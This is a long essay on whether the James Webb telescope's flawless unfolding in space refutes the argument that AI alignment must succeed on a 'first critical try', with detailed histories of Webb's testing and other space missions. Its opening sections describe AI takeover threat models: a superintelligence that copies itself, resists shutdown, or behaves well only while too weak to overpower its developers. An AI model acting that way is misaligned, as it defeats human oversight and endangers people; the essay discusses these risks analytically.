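# The James Webb telescope's deployment as evidence that humans can succeed on the first critical try

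## The claim about the first critical try and the reply from Webb

The James Webb Space Telescope is an infrared observatory that NASA and its European and Canadian partners launched on 25 December 2021. It left Earth folded inside a rocket, unfolded over the next two weeks where no repair crew could reach it, and then performed better than its designers had required. In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence, that success is a counterexample to the pessimistic argument that humanity will get only one chance to make an extremely capable AI safe, and that people seldom get anything so difficult right the first time.

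The debate is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could do otherwise. People worry most about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Developers can retrain a chatbot that ignores its instructions, but they may be unable to retrain a system that can outwit them, copy itself to other machines or prevent them from switching it off.

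The usual source for the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI is an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment.

### Point 3 of *AGI Ruin*

In point 3 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence. A try is critical when a misaligned system would kill everybody, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. He gives examples of systems at that level. One can design molecule-sized machines and has permission to build them. Another can design them, get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to put the ingredients together. A third can break into enough computers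 to build something smarter than itself. Whether a try is critical therefore depends on what the system is able to do, even if its developers never meant to give it the opportunity.

Yudkowsky grants that earlier work on weaker systems will yield "all sorts of information", but nobody can watch the powerful system fail catastrophically and then correct its design. Later in the list, he explains why he doubts that the information will carry over. Developers have to do their safety training while the system is too weak to hurt them, then rely on the results once it is strong. Some problems may not appear in weak systems at all. A model that cannot overpower its developers has had no chance to do so, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of gap between the conditions of testing and use a distribution shift.

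Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to the lack of retries. He writes that if people could go back four years each time an AI destroyed the galaxies, they would learn within a century which ideas work. He also sets a low standard for success, since he would accept any method that gave a powerful AI less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Three claims that people run together

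Talk of a "first critical try" can carry any of three claims:

- **Failure would be final.** A bad enough mistake ends the project, and in the case of AI it ends humanity.
- **The critical attempt differs from everything tested before it.** Success in the tests may not carry over.
- **Attempts of this kind usually fail.** People have a poor record when they get only one chance.

According to point 3, failure would be final, and according to the later points on distribution shift, the attempt will be new. Neither claim is about how often first tries succeed. A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* does address this, writing that the human record of doing even easy projects right on the first try "is not good".

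The claims are not always true together, as commenters showed under a follow-up essay, Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. If an asteroid were on course for Earth, space agencies with enough warning could practise on smaller rocks for years, so the shot that mattered would be final but not very new. In war, an attempt can be both final and new and still have decent odds. One commenter noted that Germany's invasion of France in 1940 was also a single-chance plan, and it worked.

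Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in another comment under *Irretrievability* that being "first" is a matter of degree, because a try is first to the extent that earlier tries were importantly different. His examples range from launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has yet crossed the edge of space to flying a capsule to the International Space Station after ten identical capsules have gone and returned safely, with only the astronauts changed.

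Kokotajlo calls a try "critical" if its failure would already be unacceptable. Whether it would be depends partly on who bears the loss. An invention that explodes is critical for the inventor and for hardly anyone else. It also depends on the safeguards that keep an error from becoming a disaster, so in practice criticality, too, is a matter of degree. Developers could make a try less critical by adding layers of monitoring and redundancy, and less of a first by running massive, realistic tests, provided that the AI could not recognise them as tests.

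Kokotajlo is a pessimist about AI, and he accepts that the first critical try would be new and that failure would be final. Even so, he would put the chance of success at about two in three if the only troubles were a single such try and the ordinary optimism of people running projects. He is more pessimistic overall partly because he expects several such tries, as each generation of AI will help to build the next. Two independent tries at those odds leave only a 44% chance of passing both. After adding secrecy, weak understanding of how AI works and, above all, the race between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies keep to their current plans.

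### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky wrote *Irretrievability* out of frustration. He says many people who work on AI safety hear "we only get one shot" and respond to a claim he never made, such as that the disaster will be instantaneous or that experiments are useless. He proposes the term "irretrievability", which might be harder to misunderstand, for the idea that a sufficiently bad failure ends the project for good.

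A project can still have only one critical try even if parts of it can be retried. A start-up can redesign its shoe many times but has one chance to succeed as a company before its money runs out. His main example is France's defence in 1940. The French had studied the First World War, built the Maginot Line of forts along much of their border and planned for a German attack, all of which counted as one attempt. The German army came through the Ardennes forest and France fell. Some commenters objected that the line did what its planners wanted by pushing the main battle into Belgium, but they did not think this refuted the argument. His other two examples are Viking 1 and Mars Observer, spacecraft that NASA lost.

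Yudkowsky thinks people learn from earlier systems, but not enough. He thinks Mars Observer would have failed sooner without the experience of previous probes. He expects the shortfall to be much worse with AI, because any experiment that people are sure to survive differs from the dangerous case. "The distribution is inherently different not least because it is safe," he writes. Similarly, someone who repays a ten-dollar loan can't necessarily be trusted with a billion dollars, because a patient thief would also repay the ten.

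The essay started an argument about who had misread whom. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, posted quotations from people he thought had answered a distorted version of the point. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had accused Yudkowsky in 2022 of conflating the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments before it. Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, had written that the framing plays down trial and error on attempts that are not critical. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had observed that people can still learn from failures that do not end in extinction.

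Christiano's wording does overstate the text, since point 3 says outright that weaker systems will be informative. The charge is harder to sustain against Marks and Carlsmith. All three were writing years before the 2026 essay, and the 2022 list is pessimistic about how far lessons from weak systems will carry over. One commenter reread the list and rated Christiano's quotation 25% a straw man and those of Marks and Carlsmith 0%. Carlsmith was offering a clarification and did not claim to be summarising anyone.

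Marks replied in the same thread that he accepts there will be critical tries. But he expects preparation with weaker AIs to change the odds substantially, and he thinks Yudkowsky seldom engages with the best reasons for expecting this. Another commenter called the disagreement quantitative, since the two sides differ over how much transfers from weak systems to strong ones. The essay's historical cases show that careful people have sometimes learned too little in advance, but they are not enough to estimate how much will transfer for AI.

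### The reply from Webb

Webb is a case where careful people learned enough beforehand to succeed on the first critical try. The mission had 344 single points of failure, which are parts or steps with no backup whose failure alone could have ended or crippled it (Shapiro, 2022, *The James Webb telescope had 344 'single point failures' before launch*). None of these ended the mission.

The Webb reply is a minor, informal argument about AI, with no school of thought behind it. *Irretrievability* received more than a hundred comments, several of which discuss spacecraft in detail, but none mentions Webb. A LessWrong post, *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, reaches a similar conclusion from the pace of invention. It argues that alignment may be close even if it looks impossibly hard today, much as current AI looked impossible to many people shortly before it arrived.

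The reply has two forms. The weak one concerns possibility:

1. Webb's unfolding was a first critical try. Nobody had unfolded this telescope in space before, and nobody could have gone to repair it.
2. It succeeded.
3. Therefore success on a first critical try is possible, and the fact that aligning a superintelligence will be such a try does not by itself show that it will fail.

The strong form concerns what people should expect:

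1. Webb's unfolding was a first critical try with hundreds of ways to fail.
2. It succeeded because its builders took exceptional care.
3. The same kind of care would work on other first critical tries, including the alignment of a superintelligence.
4. Therefore people can expect to align a superintelligence on the first critical try if they take enough care.

Both forms of the reply contradict only the claim about success rates. They need the other two claims, that failure would be final and that the critical attempt differs from everything tested before it, to hold for Webb at least to some degree, because otherwise Webb would not be an example of a first critical try. The weak form contradicts only the most extreme version of the claim about success rates, that such attempts always fail, because one success is compatible with any rate above zero. The strong form contradicts the ordinary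 version, that they usually fail, at least where the people involved are careful enough. The commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* draws a similar distinction between optimists who ask whether people could solve alignment and pessimists who ask whether they will.

Yudkowsky never held the extreme version, that having only one try makes failure certain. He opens *AGI Ruin* by saying that he isn't claiming anything is "impossible in principle". He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. His complaint is that they are not on course to manage it in time without one. In *Irretrievability* he also grants that serious engineers sometimes succeed without cheap retries, and that space probes "succeed more often than not". He comes closest to a universal claim when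 he says that alignment is not the sort of thing anyone has ever got right "on the first outing", but he is talking about poorly understood problems, which don't include a telescope built on established physics. The weak form is therefore sound, but it works only against the extreme version.

He does disagree with the strong form, mainly over its third premise. He argues that good engineers succeed at such projects partly through care, but also because they choose projects that should work according to known science, and spend their care on making them work in practice. He gives the example of asking an aerospace engineer to use the methods behind space probes to build a contagious virus that safely stops ageing. The engineer would refuse, he writes, because those methods need a good theory of what the finished virus would look like, and nobody has one. He thinks superintelligence is further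 out of reach than the virus, because biologists understand ageing better than anyone understands what goes on inside a language model.

The condition in the conclusion, "if they take enough care", is also in dispute. Yudkowsky thinks the people who built Mars Observer were far more professional than anyone running an AI company, and they still lost the spacecraft. In point 4 of *AGI Ruin*, he adds a deadline. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading one can. In his view, having only one try would be frightening by historical standards even with unlimited time, and so would having a deadline even with unlimited tries. Webb's engineers had only one try, but they had no such deadline. According to Shapiro, about 20,000 people worked on the telescope for almost two decades.

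## How Webb was tested and unfolded

Webb had to fold because it was too big for any rocket. The largest rockets available had nose cones only about 5 metres wide, as Menzel, Parrish and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons learned from systems engineering on the James Webb Space Telescope*, a retrospective by NASA engineers who worked on the project. Webb needed a mirror more than 6 metres across to collect enough faint infrared light from the early universe. It also had to stay extremely cold, because a warm telescope gives off infrared light of its own, so its designers shaded the mirror with a sunshield the size of a tennis court, made of five layers of plastic film as thin as a human hair.

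Astronauts could repair the Hubble telescope because it orbits close to Earth, but they could not reach Webb, which operates about 1.5 million kilometres away, roughly four times as far as the Moon. Webb circles a gravitational balance point called L2, where one shield can block heat from both the Sun and the Earth.

Of the 344 single-point failures, 295 involved the unfolding, mostly of the sunshield. The other 49 remain for the whole mission. GeekWire quoted Mike Menzel, the lead systems engineer, as saying they are "typical of all missions" and include things like propulsion tanks. Webb's unusual risk therefore lay in the 295, which the team expected to get through in about two weeks. The team had eliminated about three quarters of the 344 by the time it finished tightening the sunshield on 4 January 2022, according to Spaceflight Now's *‘We nailed it!’ Webb clears major hurdle with full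 sunshade deployment*.

Many of the single-point failures were release devices, which held parts still during launch and then let go. In each one, a tightly wound wire clamps a two-piece spool around a rod. An electric current breaks a fuse wire, the wound wire springs loose, and the spool comes apart and frees the rod. Webb had 178 of these devices, and 107 of them held the pins that ran through the folded sunshield. Each device had two electrical circuits, either of which could trigger it, but the mechanism itself had no backup.

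### What the odds would be

If each of *n* items fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that they all work is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that each item fails | Number of items | Chance that all of them work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 344 | about 3% |
| 0.1% | 344 | about 71% |
| 0.1% | 295 | about 74% |
| 0.03% | 344 | about 90% |

If each part had worked only 99 times in 100, the mission would almost certainly have failed. For a 90% chance of overall success, each part had to fail less than about 0.03% of the time, or less than once in 3,000 attempts.

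The real items were not equally reliable, and engineers had numerical estimates for only some of them. In *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, Kalia, Evans and colleagues used conservative assumptions to estimate each release device's reliability at between 0.9994 and 0.9996. Multiplying that across 178 devices gives a 90% to 93% chance that all of them would work, before counting motors, hinges or cables.

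Assuming that failures are independent could make the estimated chance of success too low or too high. One assembly mistake might spoil many devices at once, causing failures to cluster. If each item's own failure rate stays the same, clustering makes a perfect run more likely than the multiplication implies. In the extreme case, where 344 items with a 0.1% failure rate either all fail together or all work, the chance of success is 99.9%. But parts that work individually can still interfere with each other, which a list of single parts may miss. Kalia and colleagues warn that reliability figures don't fully account for shared causes, tight clearances, workmanship or interactions between hardware and software. The multiplication also leaves out the people on the ground, who could sometimes rescue a step that had gone wrong.

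### Testing the telescope in pieces

Menzel and colleagues call Webb "inherently untestable" as a complete observatory, because no vacuum chamber could hold it with the sunshield open. Engineers tested the telescope and its instruments at very low temperatures in Houston, and the spacecraft and sunshield at warmer temperatures in California. They checked computer models of the parts against these tests, then joined the models together.

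The Houston test was so difficult that engineers practised first on the Pathfinder, a full-scale replica of the centre of the telescope, including the backplane that supports the mirror. They fitted it with two spare segments of the main mirror and a spare secondary mirror, and ran three rounds of tests. The real telescope then spent about 100 days in the chamber in 2017, partly during Hurricane Harvey. The test showed that a strip of black film around the mirror had too little slack, so it pulled on the backplane as it shrank in the cold. Engineers loosened the film but did not repeat the test, so the repair went into space unproven. It worked almost exactly as they expected.

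They also built two models of the sunshield. They used a full-scale one to practise folding, which matters as much for a sunshield as for a parachute. In 2009 they put a one-third-scale model in a vacuum chamber, and its temperatures did not match their predictions. *Designing a new, large, complex observatory* (Arenberg, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) traces the error to a simplifying assumption that the material absorbed and emitted heat equally well. The engineers replaced that assumption with a slower, more general calculation wherever the difference mattered.

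Aerospace engineers try to "test as you fly", which means testing hardware in the conditions it will meet in use. For Webb they had to make several exceptions:

| What engineers could not reproduce | How they allowed for it |
|---|---|
| Weightlessness | They held up parts with special supports and left margins in the design for error. |
| The whole observatory, open in a cold vacuum | They tested large sections and scale models, then combined the results in computer models. |
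| Unfolding the complete sunshield in the cold | They measured the drag on smaller assemblies in the cold, then unfolded the whole at room temperature. |
| Firing the release devices that would fly | Each could fire only once, so they tested others of the same design and inspected how workers built and installed the ones for flight. |

Arenberg and colleagues, who worked for the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, call their chief lesson the "Problem of Newness". Engineers must set requirements for a telescope that goes far beyond its predecessors before anyone fully understands how it will behave. When the team set Webb's requirements in 2004, its heat-flow model had about 7% of the elements it would eventually have. The team did not plot this growth until late 2022, a year after launch.

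They describe the problem with a formula for the uncertainty in any measure of performance, such as the temperature of an instrument:

σ² = S₁²σ₁² + S₂²σ₂² + … + Sₘ²σₘ² + R

Here σ₁², σ₂² and so on are the variances in the *m* properties of the design that engineers know to matter, and each S is how strongly performance depends on the corresponding property. R is a reserve for properties they have not yet discovered. Since every term is positive, each newly discovered property uses up some of the reserve. Engineers have to choose R at the start, when there is no similar telescope to base it on. Webb's first reserve for cooling was too small. After the critical design review in 2010, the estimated margin for one instrument fell below zero, and the team had to add a radiator, which also had to unfold in space.

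The project had 37 critical-item control plans for the single-point failures. They set out the design, inspection and testing steps meant to make each failure less likely. In 2019 NASA brought in a reliability engineer from its human spaceflight programme to lead an expansion of the plans to cover shared causes and interactions between parts as well. At the strictest level, work stopped until a NASA expert had inspected and signed off the step. The final plans included about 600 inspection points at the launch site alone.

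The people who would operate Webb prepared in much the same way. Parrish and Starr (2022), who helped to run the operation, describe the preparations in *Launching and Deploying the James Webb Space Telescope*. The team planned more than 500 activities for the first six months and wrote contingency plans for each. Webb had no cameras to show it unfolding, so engineers worked out in advance what other evidence could show that a step had succeeded if a sensor gave no reading, such as a change in temperature or a slight movement of the spacecraft. They also changed the software so that controllers could spin Webb to try to free a stuck part.

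### Faults found before launch

The first time engineers unfolded the flight sunshield, in November 2017, a cable snagged. A plastic clip released it later than expected, and the cable went slack and looped around the housing of a neighbouring spring. Menzel and colleagues write that this would have been a severe failure in space. Engineers had not anticipated the problem, even though they had already practised with the full-scale model. They added guards, resized the clips and checked the slack in all the other tensioning cables.

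In late April 2018, after a test in which loud noise imitated the launch, technicians found that fasteners had come off the covers protecting the folded sunshield. Some had fallen into the spacecraft. The fasteners came loose because workers, worried that protruding bolts might snag the sunshield, had tightened the lock nuts only until they were level with the ends of the bolts, so the locking mechanism no longer gripped properly. AmericaSpace's *Complexity, Human Errors & Other Factors Delay Webb Telescope Launch Again* (2018) quotes this explanation from an independent review board's report, which NASA published that June. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019) that 5.5 months had been set aside for the cover problem.

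The board's chair, Tom Young, named two other costly human errors in testimony to the House Science Committee (2018). Workers had damaged propulsion valves by cleaning them with a solvent that nobody had checked with the manufacturer, and they had connected test wiring to flight hardware without adequate inspection. According to Kalia and colleagues, human errors added $600 million and 18 months to the project. The board made 32 recommendations, and NASA moved the launch to 2021 and raised its total cost estimate to $9.66 billion. By May 2021, the project's cost had grown 95% and its schedule had slipped 88 months, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021).

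More faults appeared after the review. In October 2019, one of the 107 sunshield release devices failed to open when engineers fired its backup circuit. It did open on the main circuit, and controllers would use both circuits in flight, so the team classed the event as an anomaly rather than a failure. Earlier spacecraft had used these devices, but the investigation found several ways they could fail that nobody had known about. The supplier's reliability figure was based on neither test data nor field experience. Engineers changed the devices' design slightly and made assembly and inspection stricter. Four electronics boxes also failed during testing in 2019 and 2021, and the team repaired or replaced them.

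These faults show the value of testing, but also how much the engineers had missed. The snag and the loose nuts came from decisions that had looked sensible on paper. The engineers found these faults because the project had enough time and money to keep testing the real hardware, even after its original schedule and budget had run out.

### The decision to stop testing

A year before launch, NASA had to decide whether to unfold the sunshield on the ground once more. Jesse Leitner and Tupper Hyde, two senior NASA engineers from outside the project team, spent three months assessing the risks. They describe their work in Aerospace America's *How NASA Decided Webb Was Ready* (2022). None of the sunshield tests had gone entirely to plan, and each had led to a correction or improvement. Many people had expected Webb to unfold flawlessly several times in a row before NASA would launch it.

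Leitner and Hyde concluded that another test would probably make matters worse. They attributed the recent problems to two causes. Gravity made the huge, flexible structure sag in ways that it would not in space, and the supports could only partly cancel this effect. Folding and handling during the tests also weakened the sunshield material. Another test on the ground would add to this wear and would still be affected by gravity.

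They put the chance of outright mission failure, from an interaction that the ground tests had missed, in NASA's lowest risk band, between 0.1% and 2%. Multiplying the release-device figures gives a much higher chance, 7% to 10%, of at least one failure. The two numbers are hard to compare because the higher one is based on conservative assumptions about individual parts, while the lower one is a judgement about the whole system. There was no record of similar telescopes to check either number against. NASA accepted the risk and shipped Webb to French Guiana in September 2021.

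### Two weeks of unfolding

Webb needed its first correction before it left the ground. About an hour before launch on 25 December 2021, the propellant lines were cooling towards their lower temperature limit because engineers had underestimated how much the rocket's cold fuel tanks and the air conditioning around the telescope would chill them. Teams on two continents wrote new commands on the spot to switch on backup heaters, and the countdown continued.

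The solar panel opened automatically about half an hour after launch. People on the ground controlled every later deployment. Twelve and a half hours into the flight, Webb fired its thruster for about an hour to correct its course. The burn was urgent because delaying it would have used more fuel. Engineers had planned for the rocket to leave Webb slightly too slow, because Webb could not brake without turning its optics towards the Sun.

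On 28 December controllers lowered the two pallets that held the folded sunshield. Each took about 20 minutes to move, but the whole process took hours because controllers also had to check temperatures, warm up components and release locks. The next day they raised the telescope 1.2 metres away from the warm spacecraft. On 30 December they opened a flap that balances the pressure of sunlight, then rolled back most of the protective covers.

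The most serious scare came on 31 December. Controllers fired the last row of release devices on one side, but the switches that should have confirmed that the cover had rolled up did not respond. They sent the commands again and still got no confirmation. A stuck device could have ended the mission. After investigating for about two hours, engineers noticed that one sensor's temperature had dropped sharply, which could only have happened if the rolled-up cover was now shading it. The gyroscopes had also registered movement. Parrish and Starr think that the cover's springs were colder than predicted and rolled it up so vigorously that it ended up out of the switches' reach. By late that evening controllers had extended both booms that pull the sunshield out sideways.

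They then stopped for two days, the first to rest. On the second, engineers adjusted the power system because the solar panel was producing less electricity than it should. They had modelled Webb in many half-open positions to make sure it would be safe, but had not worked out how the panel's temperature in those positions would affect its output. The motors that would tighten the sunshield were also running hotter than expected, so engineers turned Webb relative to the Sun to cool them.

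On 3 January, motors began reeling in 90 cables to pull the sunshield's five layers taut and apart. They tightened three layers that day and two the next. According to NASA, its sunshield manager, James Cooper, called this the hardest part to test on the ground. Engineers tracked the tightening by the motors' position and electric current, which changed in recognisable ways as each layer latched. Webb then deployed its secondary mirror, followed by the two side sections of its main mirror on 7 and 8 January.

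The deployment was less smooth than some accounts suggest. On 31 December, controllers worked through several steps of a contingency procedure, although GeekWire reported that the team never needed its contingency plans, and Kalia and colleagues write that the deployment succeeded "without a single hitch". The team solved problems throughout the deployment, but none of them damaged the telescope.

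### How far it was a first try

Kokotajlo's idea that a try is first to the extent that earlier ones were importantly different fits Webb well. The same people had unfolded the same sunshield on the ground, with the same motors, and had rehearsed the commands. Marc Roth, who led mechanical deployments at Northrop Grumman, said in *James Webb Space Telescope fully deploys, Northrop Grumman marks sunshield success* (Gebhardt and Warren, 2022) that the deployment "almost didn't feel real" because the team had watched Webb unfold so many times. As they tightened the sunshield, engineers could compare the new data with data from the ground tests and see that they matched.

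Weightlessness, the cold and the use of the whole observatory at once were new. For the tightening, the engineers could predict only a range for the system's behavior, and the results fell in the middle of it. But the energetic covers and the underperforming solar panel both resulted from temperatures the engineers had not properly allowed for. The telescope had enough margin to tolerate these mistakes, and the team had enough time to understand them.

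The unfolding was also split into about 50 major deployments, and after the first half-day controllers could pause between them with the spacecraft in a safe state. They could repeat a command, switch to spare electronics, turn the spacecraft towards or away from the Sun, or change the order of the steps, but they could not mend a torn membrane or refold the sunshield and start again. When the cable snagged in 2017, it was in a factory in California, where engineers could reach in and fit a guard. If it had snagged in space, controllers would have had little left to try except spinning the spacecraft.

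## Other space missions with only one chance

Like Webb, Yudkowsky's two spacecraft examples in *Irretrievability*, Mars Observer and Viking 1, were beyond the reach of a repair crew. But the official records differ from his account of how they were lost, which affects how strongly they count against Webb.

### Mars Observer

Mars Observer left Earth in September 1992 to study Mars from orbit. Controllers lost contact with it on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to arrive, and never heard from it again. They had programmed it to pressurise its propellant tanks by firing small explosive charges to open valves and let in helium. Engineers feared that the shock would damage the transmitter, so the spacecraft switched it off first, as planned.

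The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) had no wreckage and no data, so it considered about 60 possible failures and eliminated those that did not fit the facts. It concluded that the most probable cause was oxidiser leaking into the pipes that supplied helium to both the fuel and oxidiser tanks. The main engines' fuel and oxidiser ignite on contact, and two one-way valves in a row were supposed to keep the oxidiser out of those pipes. The board thought that some oxidiser seeped through the valves over eleven months and condensed in the cold tubing beyond. Helium rushing through the pipes would then have swept it into the fuel line.

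One or two grams could have leaked even if both valves worked normally, and burning less than a tenth of a gram could release enough heat to melt a centimetre of the tubing. Helium escaping from a burst pipe would have set the spacecraft spinning, perhaps too fast to communicate or charge its batteries. The board could not prove any of this, and it kept three other explanations open, including a short circuit.

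Yudkowsky places the explosion at the engine's restart, but the engine was not due to fire until almost three days after the pressurisation. He is right, strictly speaking, that no test on Earth would have faithfully reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. But when NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, tested identical valves on the ground after the loss, it measured a "rather surprising" amount of leakage within days.

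Engineers could therefore have found the leak before launch if they had thought to look for it. They had accepted the valves because the same designs had worked on satellites orbiting Earth, where the pipes stay warm and a slow leak matters less. Judging the danger would have been harder, because when Air Force researchers mixed the two propellants in similar pipework, most trials produced no surge in pressure, but one reached about 300 atmospheres.

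The original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, which would have left little time for a leak. Managers decided in February 1992 to postpone the step because early pressurisation had caused problems on other spacecraft, according to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994). If the board was right about the leak, this precaution contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

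The board thought the spacecraft was generally well designed, but it was much less impressed than Yudkowsky by the people and methods behind it. NASA had planned to buy a slightly modified production-line satellite at a fixed price, and it kept to that approach even after the changes had made the spacecraft a one-off. Nobody independently checked the software. When investigators opened a spare power unit, they found misaligned parts, as well as parts that inspectors had approved even though they lacked a required compound. Mars Observer is therefore weak evidence against the strong form of the Webb reply, because its builders took less care than Webb's.

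Controllers spent two months trying to restore contact. They tried to switch on a separate small transmitter while radio telescopes in the United States and Britain listened for it. This almost certainly could not have worked, because an earlier command had put the spacecraft into a mode in which that transmitter could not start. Nobody realised this until the board was writing its report. The board thought that a slower procedure, with the main transmitter left on, might have let controllers catch the fault in time. Webb's controllers were able to work slowly and stay in contact with the telescope when its sunshield cover seemed to be stuck.

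### Viking 1

Viking 1 made the first successful American landing on Mars in July 1976, so it is an odd example of a failed first try. The lander was still working six years later. *Over and out* (The Press, 1983) reported that when NASA gave it up for lost, the agency insisted the mission was in no way a failure, because the lander had far outlived its 90-day minimum.

By January 1982, three of the Viking 1 lander's four batteries were losing capacity. Specialists worked out a new way to charge them, and controllers added it to the lander's instructions (Mudgway 1983, *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*). After one transmission that November, the lander went silent. Yudkowsky writes that the update had overwritten the software that pointed the antenna. According to a newsletter from AMSAT, an amateur-radio satellite organisation, the new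 commands had passed an error check, but the programmers' chart of the lander's memory was out of date, so they put the commands in a place that was already in use.

The lander communicated directly with Earth. *Irretrievability* states that its antenna pointed at the Viking orbiter, but controllers had switched the orbiter off in 1980. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to the steerable antenna, so controllers could neither send commands nor receive data unless the pointing program worked. Yudkowsky's main point about the case is that the update destroyed the only means of correcting it, and he is right. JPL tried for months to regain contact, then listened on 5 May 1983 for a transmission that the lander was programmed to start by itself.

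Viking's engineers had better ways to check their work in 1975 than in 1982. When the battery charger on Viking 2 failed to respond on the way to Mars in 1975, they used a duplicate lander in Denver to investigate, according to a NASA history hosted on Solar Views. By 1982 the project had a small staff and low priority, and ground stations loaded its commands by hand.

NASA later lost another spacecraft to a similar mistake. In 2006 an update to Mars Global Surveyor, which had orbited Mars for nine years, wrote data to the wrong part of its memory. Scientific American reported that a later command led the spacecraft to turn one of its batteries towards the Sun. The battery overheated, which registered as a full charge, so the spacecraft stopped charging its batteries. Both losses show that a distant spacecraft remains fragile, but they came after years of successful operation, so they are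 weak evidence about first tries.

### Hubble, Galileo and Curiosity

The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a main mirror that its makers had polished very precisely to the wrong shape. They had checked it with an optical instrument in which one lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Two less precise instruments had shown that something was wrong, but the makers trusted the more precise one and dismissed the other results. Repeating the main test would have given the same wrong result. NASA never tested the focus of the complete telescope on the ground. Hubble's first try failed, but it was not critical, because astronauts could repair the telescope in orbit. In 1993 they installed corrective optics and a new camera, and Hubble went on to work very well.

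Galileo, which NASA launched towards Jupiter in 1989, had a main antenna that was meant to open like an umbrella. It had opened in ground tests, but in space some of its ribs stuck, most likely because lubricant had worn off while trucks carried the antenna back and forth across the United States during launch delays. Engineers turned the spacecraft to warm and cool the antenna, and pulsed the antenna's motors thousands of times, but the ribs stayed stuck. They used Galileo's small secondary antenna instead, wrote software to compress the spacecraft's data, and improved the receiving stations on Earth. The data came back at a tiny fraction of the planned rate, but the mission still met about 70% of its scientific goals.

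The Curiosity rover's landing on Mars in August 2012 is a better match for Webb. The rover weighed about 900 kilograms, too much for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers. Its engineers instead used a "sky crane", a rocket-powered platform that lowered the rover on cables. Nobody had landed anything this way before. Engineers tested the parachute in a wind tunnel, flew the landing radar on aircraft and practised lowering the rover, but they could not rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where the air is much thicker and gravity is stronger. They relied on simulations to predict how the parts would work together.

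Curiosity's descent to Mars took about seven minutes, and a radio signal took about fourteen to reach Earth, so controllers could not intervene. Webb's team had two weeks and could stop between steps, so Curiosity's landing was the stricter test in that respect. The landing worked, and NASA used the same method again for the Perseverance rover in 2021.

New technology was not always the main danger. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team reviewed several missions from the late 1990s, including Deep Space 1 and Mars Climate Orbiter, which both launched in 1998. Deep Space 1 succeeded, even though NASA launched it to test new technologies such as ion propulsion. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost when a navigation error sent it into the Martian atmosphere.

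### How often first attempts work

These cases cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because missions become famous for going unusually well or badly. NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions* doesn't help either, since it lists only things that went wrong.

CubeSats, very small satellites often built by university students from standard parts, come closer to a fair sample of beginners. In a comment on *Irretrievability*, a former aerospace engineer wrote that about half of all CubeSats launched up to around 2009 never made contact or went silent within days. The figure later fell to about 20%. The commenter attributes the improvement mostly to companies that launched many copies of one design, and to the sale of parts already flown on other people's satellites. Excluding those cases, the commenter guesses that more than half of truly naive attempts still fail, perhaps 80%.

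The same commenter estimates that 60% of new upper stages, the parts of a rocket that fire last, have worked on their first flight. That number came from ChatGPT, so it deserves little weight. The CubeSat figures are more useful, but they are a poor guide to Webb because a student team loses less if a cheap satellite fails and so has less reason to spend years testing it. If Yudkowsky is right that most space probes succeed, experienced teams with large budgets do better than the early CubeSat builders did, even though their missions are much harder.

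### A first try on a tabletop

In *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*, alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a workshop exercise he created around this problem. A metal ball will roll down a toy-car ramp and off the edge of a table, and participants have to place a cup on the floor where the ball will land. They may measure anything and test parts of the run, but they get only one complete attempt.

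The post follows two characters based on real participants. Alison, who represents the typical participant, looks up the physics and calculates the ball's speed from the height of the ramp. She notices that the ramp bends, but ignores it because the effect looks too hard to work out. She also forgets at first that a rolling ball uses some of its energy to spin, but catches that mistake. The ball still misses the cup completely.

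Robert, the successful one, checks each part of the problem separately. He films a falling ball and confirms that it moves as the textbook predicts. Then he films the ball rolling down the ramp, with someone stopping it at the bottom, and sees how much the ramp bends. He realises that he needs only the ball's speed as it leaves the ramp, which he can measure from the video, so he doesn't have to understand the ramp itself. He takes several more videos to see whether the speed is consistent, and moves the cup half an inch further out on a hunch. The ball hits the back of the cup and knocks it over, which counts as a success.

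Wentworth estimates that only 5% to 15% of attempts succeed, and that about half of those successes are luck. About half of those who measured the speed from video succeeded, though he recalls only four such cases. One group that failed had averaged its measured speed with its calculated one, as a compromise between two members.

A commenter objected that Robert's solution feels like cheating, because the rules discourage tests that cover more than about half of the run. Wentworth, when asked, agreed that the task would be much harder without rolling the ball to the end of the ramp. His advice to test the parts and look for anything strange fits the space missions. Webb's engineers found a snagged cable that way, and JPL's leak tests might have saved Mars Observer if they had come two years earlier. But the advice works only if the people in charge allow tests that are close enough to real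 conditions.

### What one success says about the odds

Wentworth also points out that the first atomic bomb worked in its first full test, in 1945. A pessimist could answer with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when a hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misunderstood how one form of lithium would react. Either side can find more examples like these, so it matters how people choose them.

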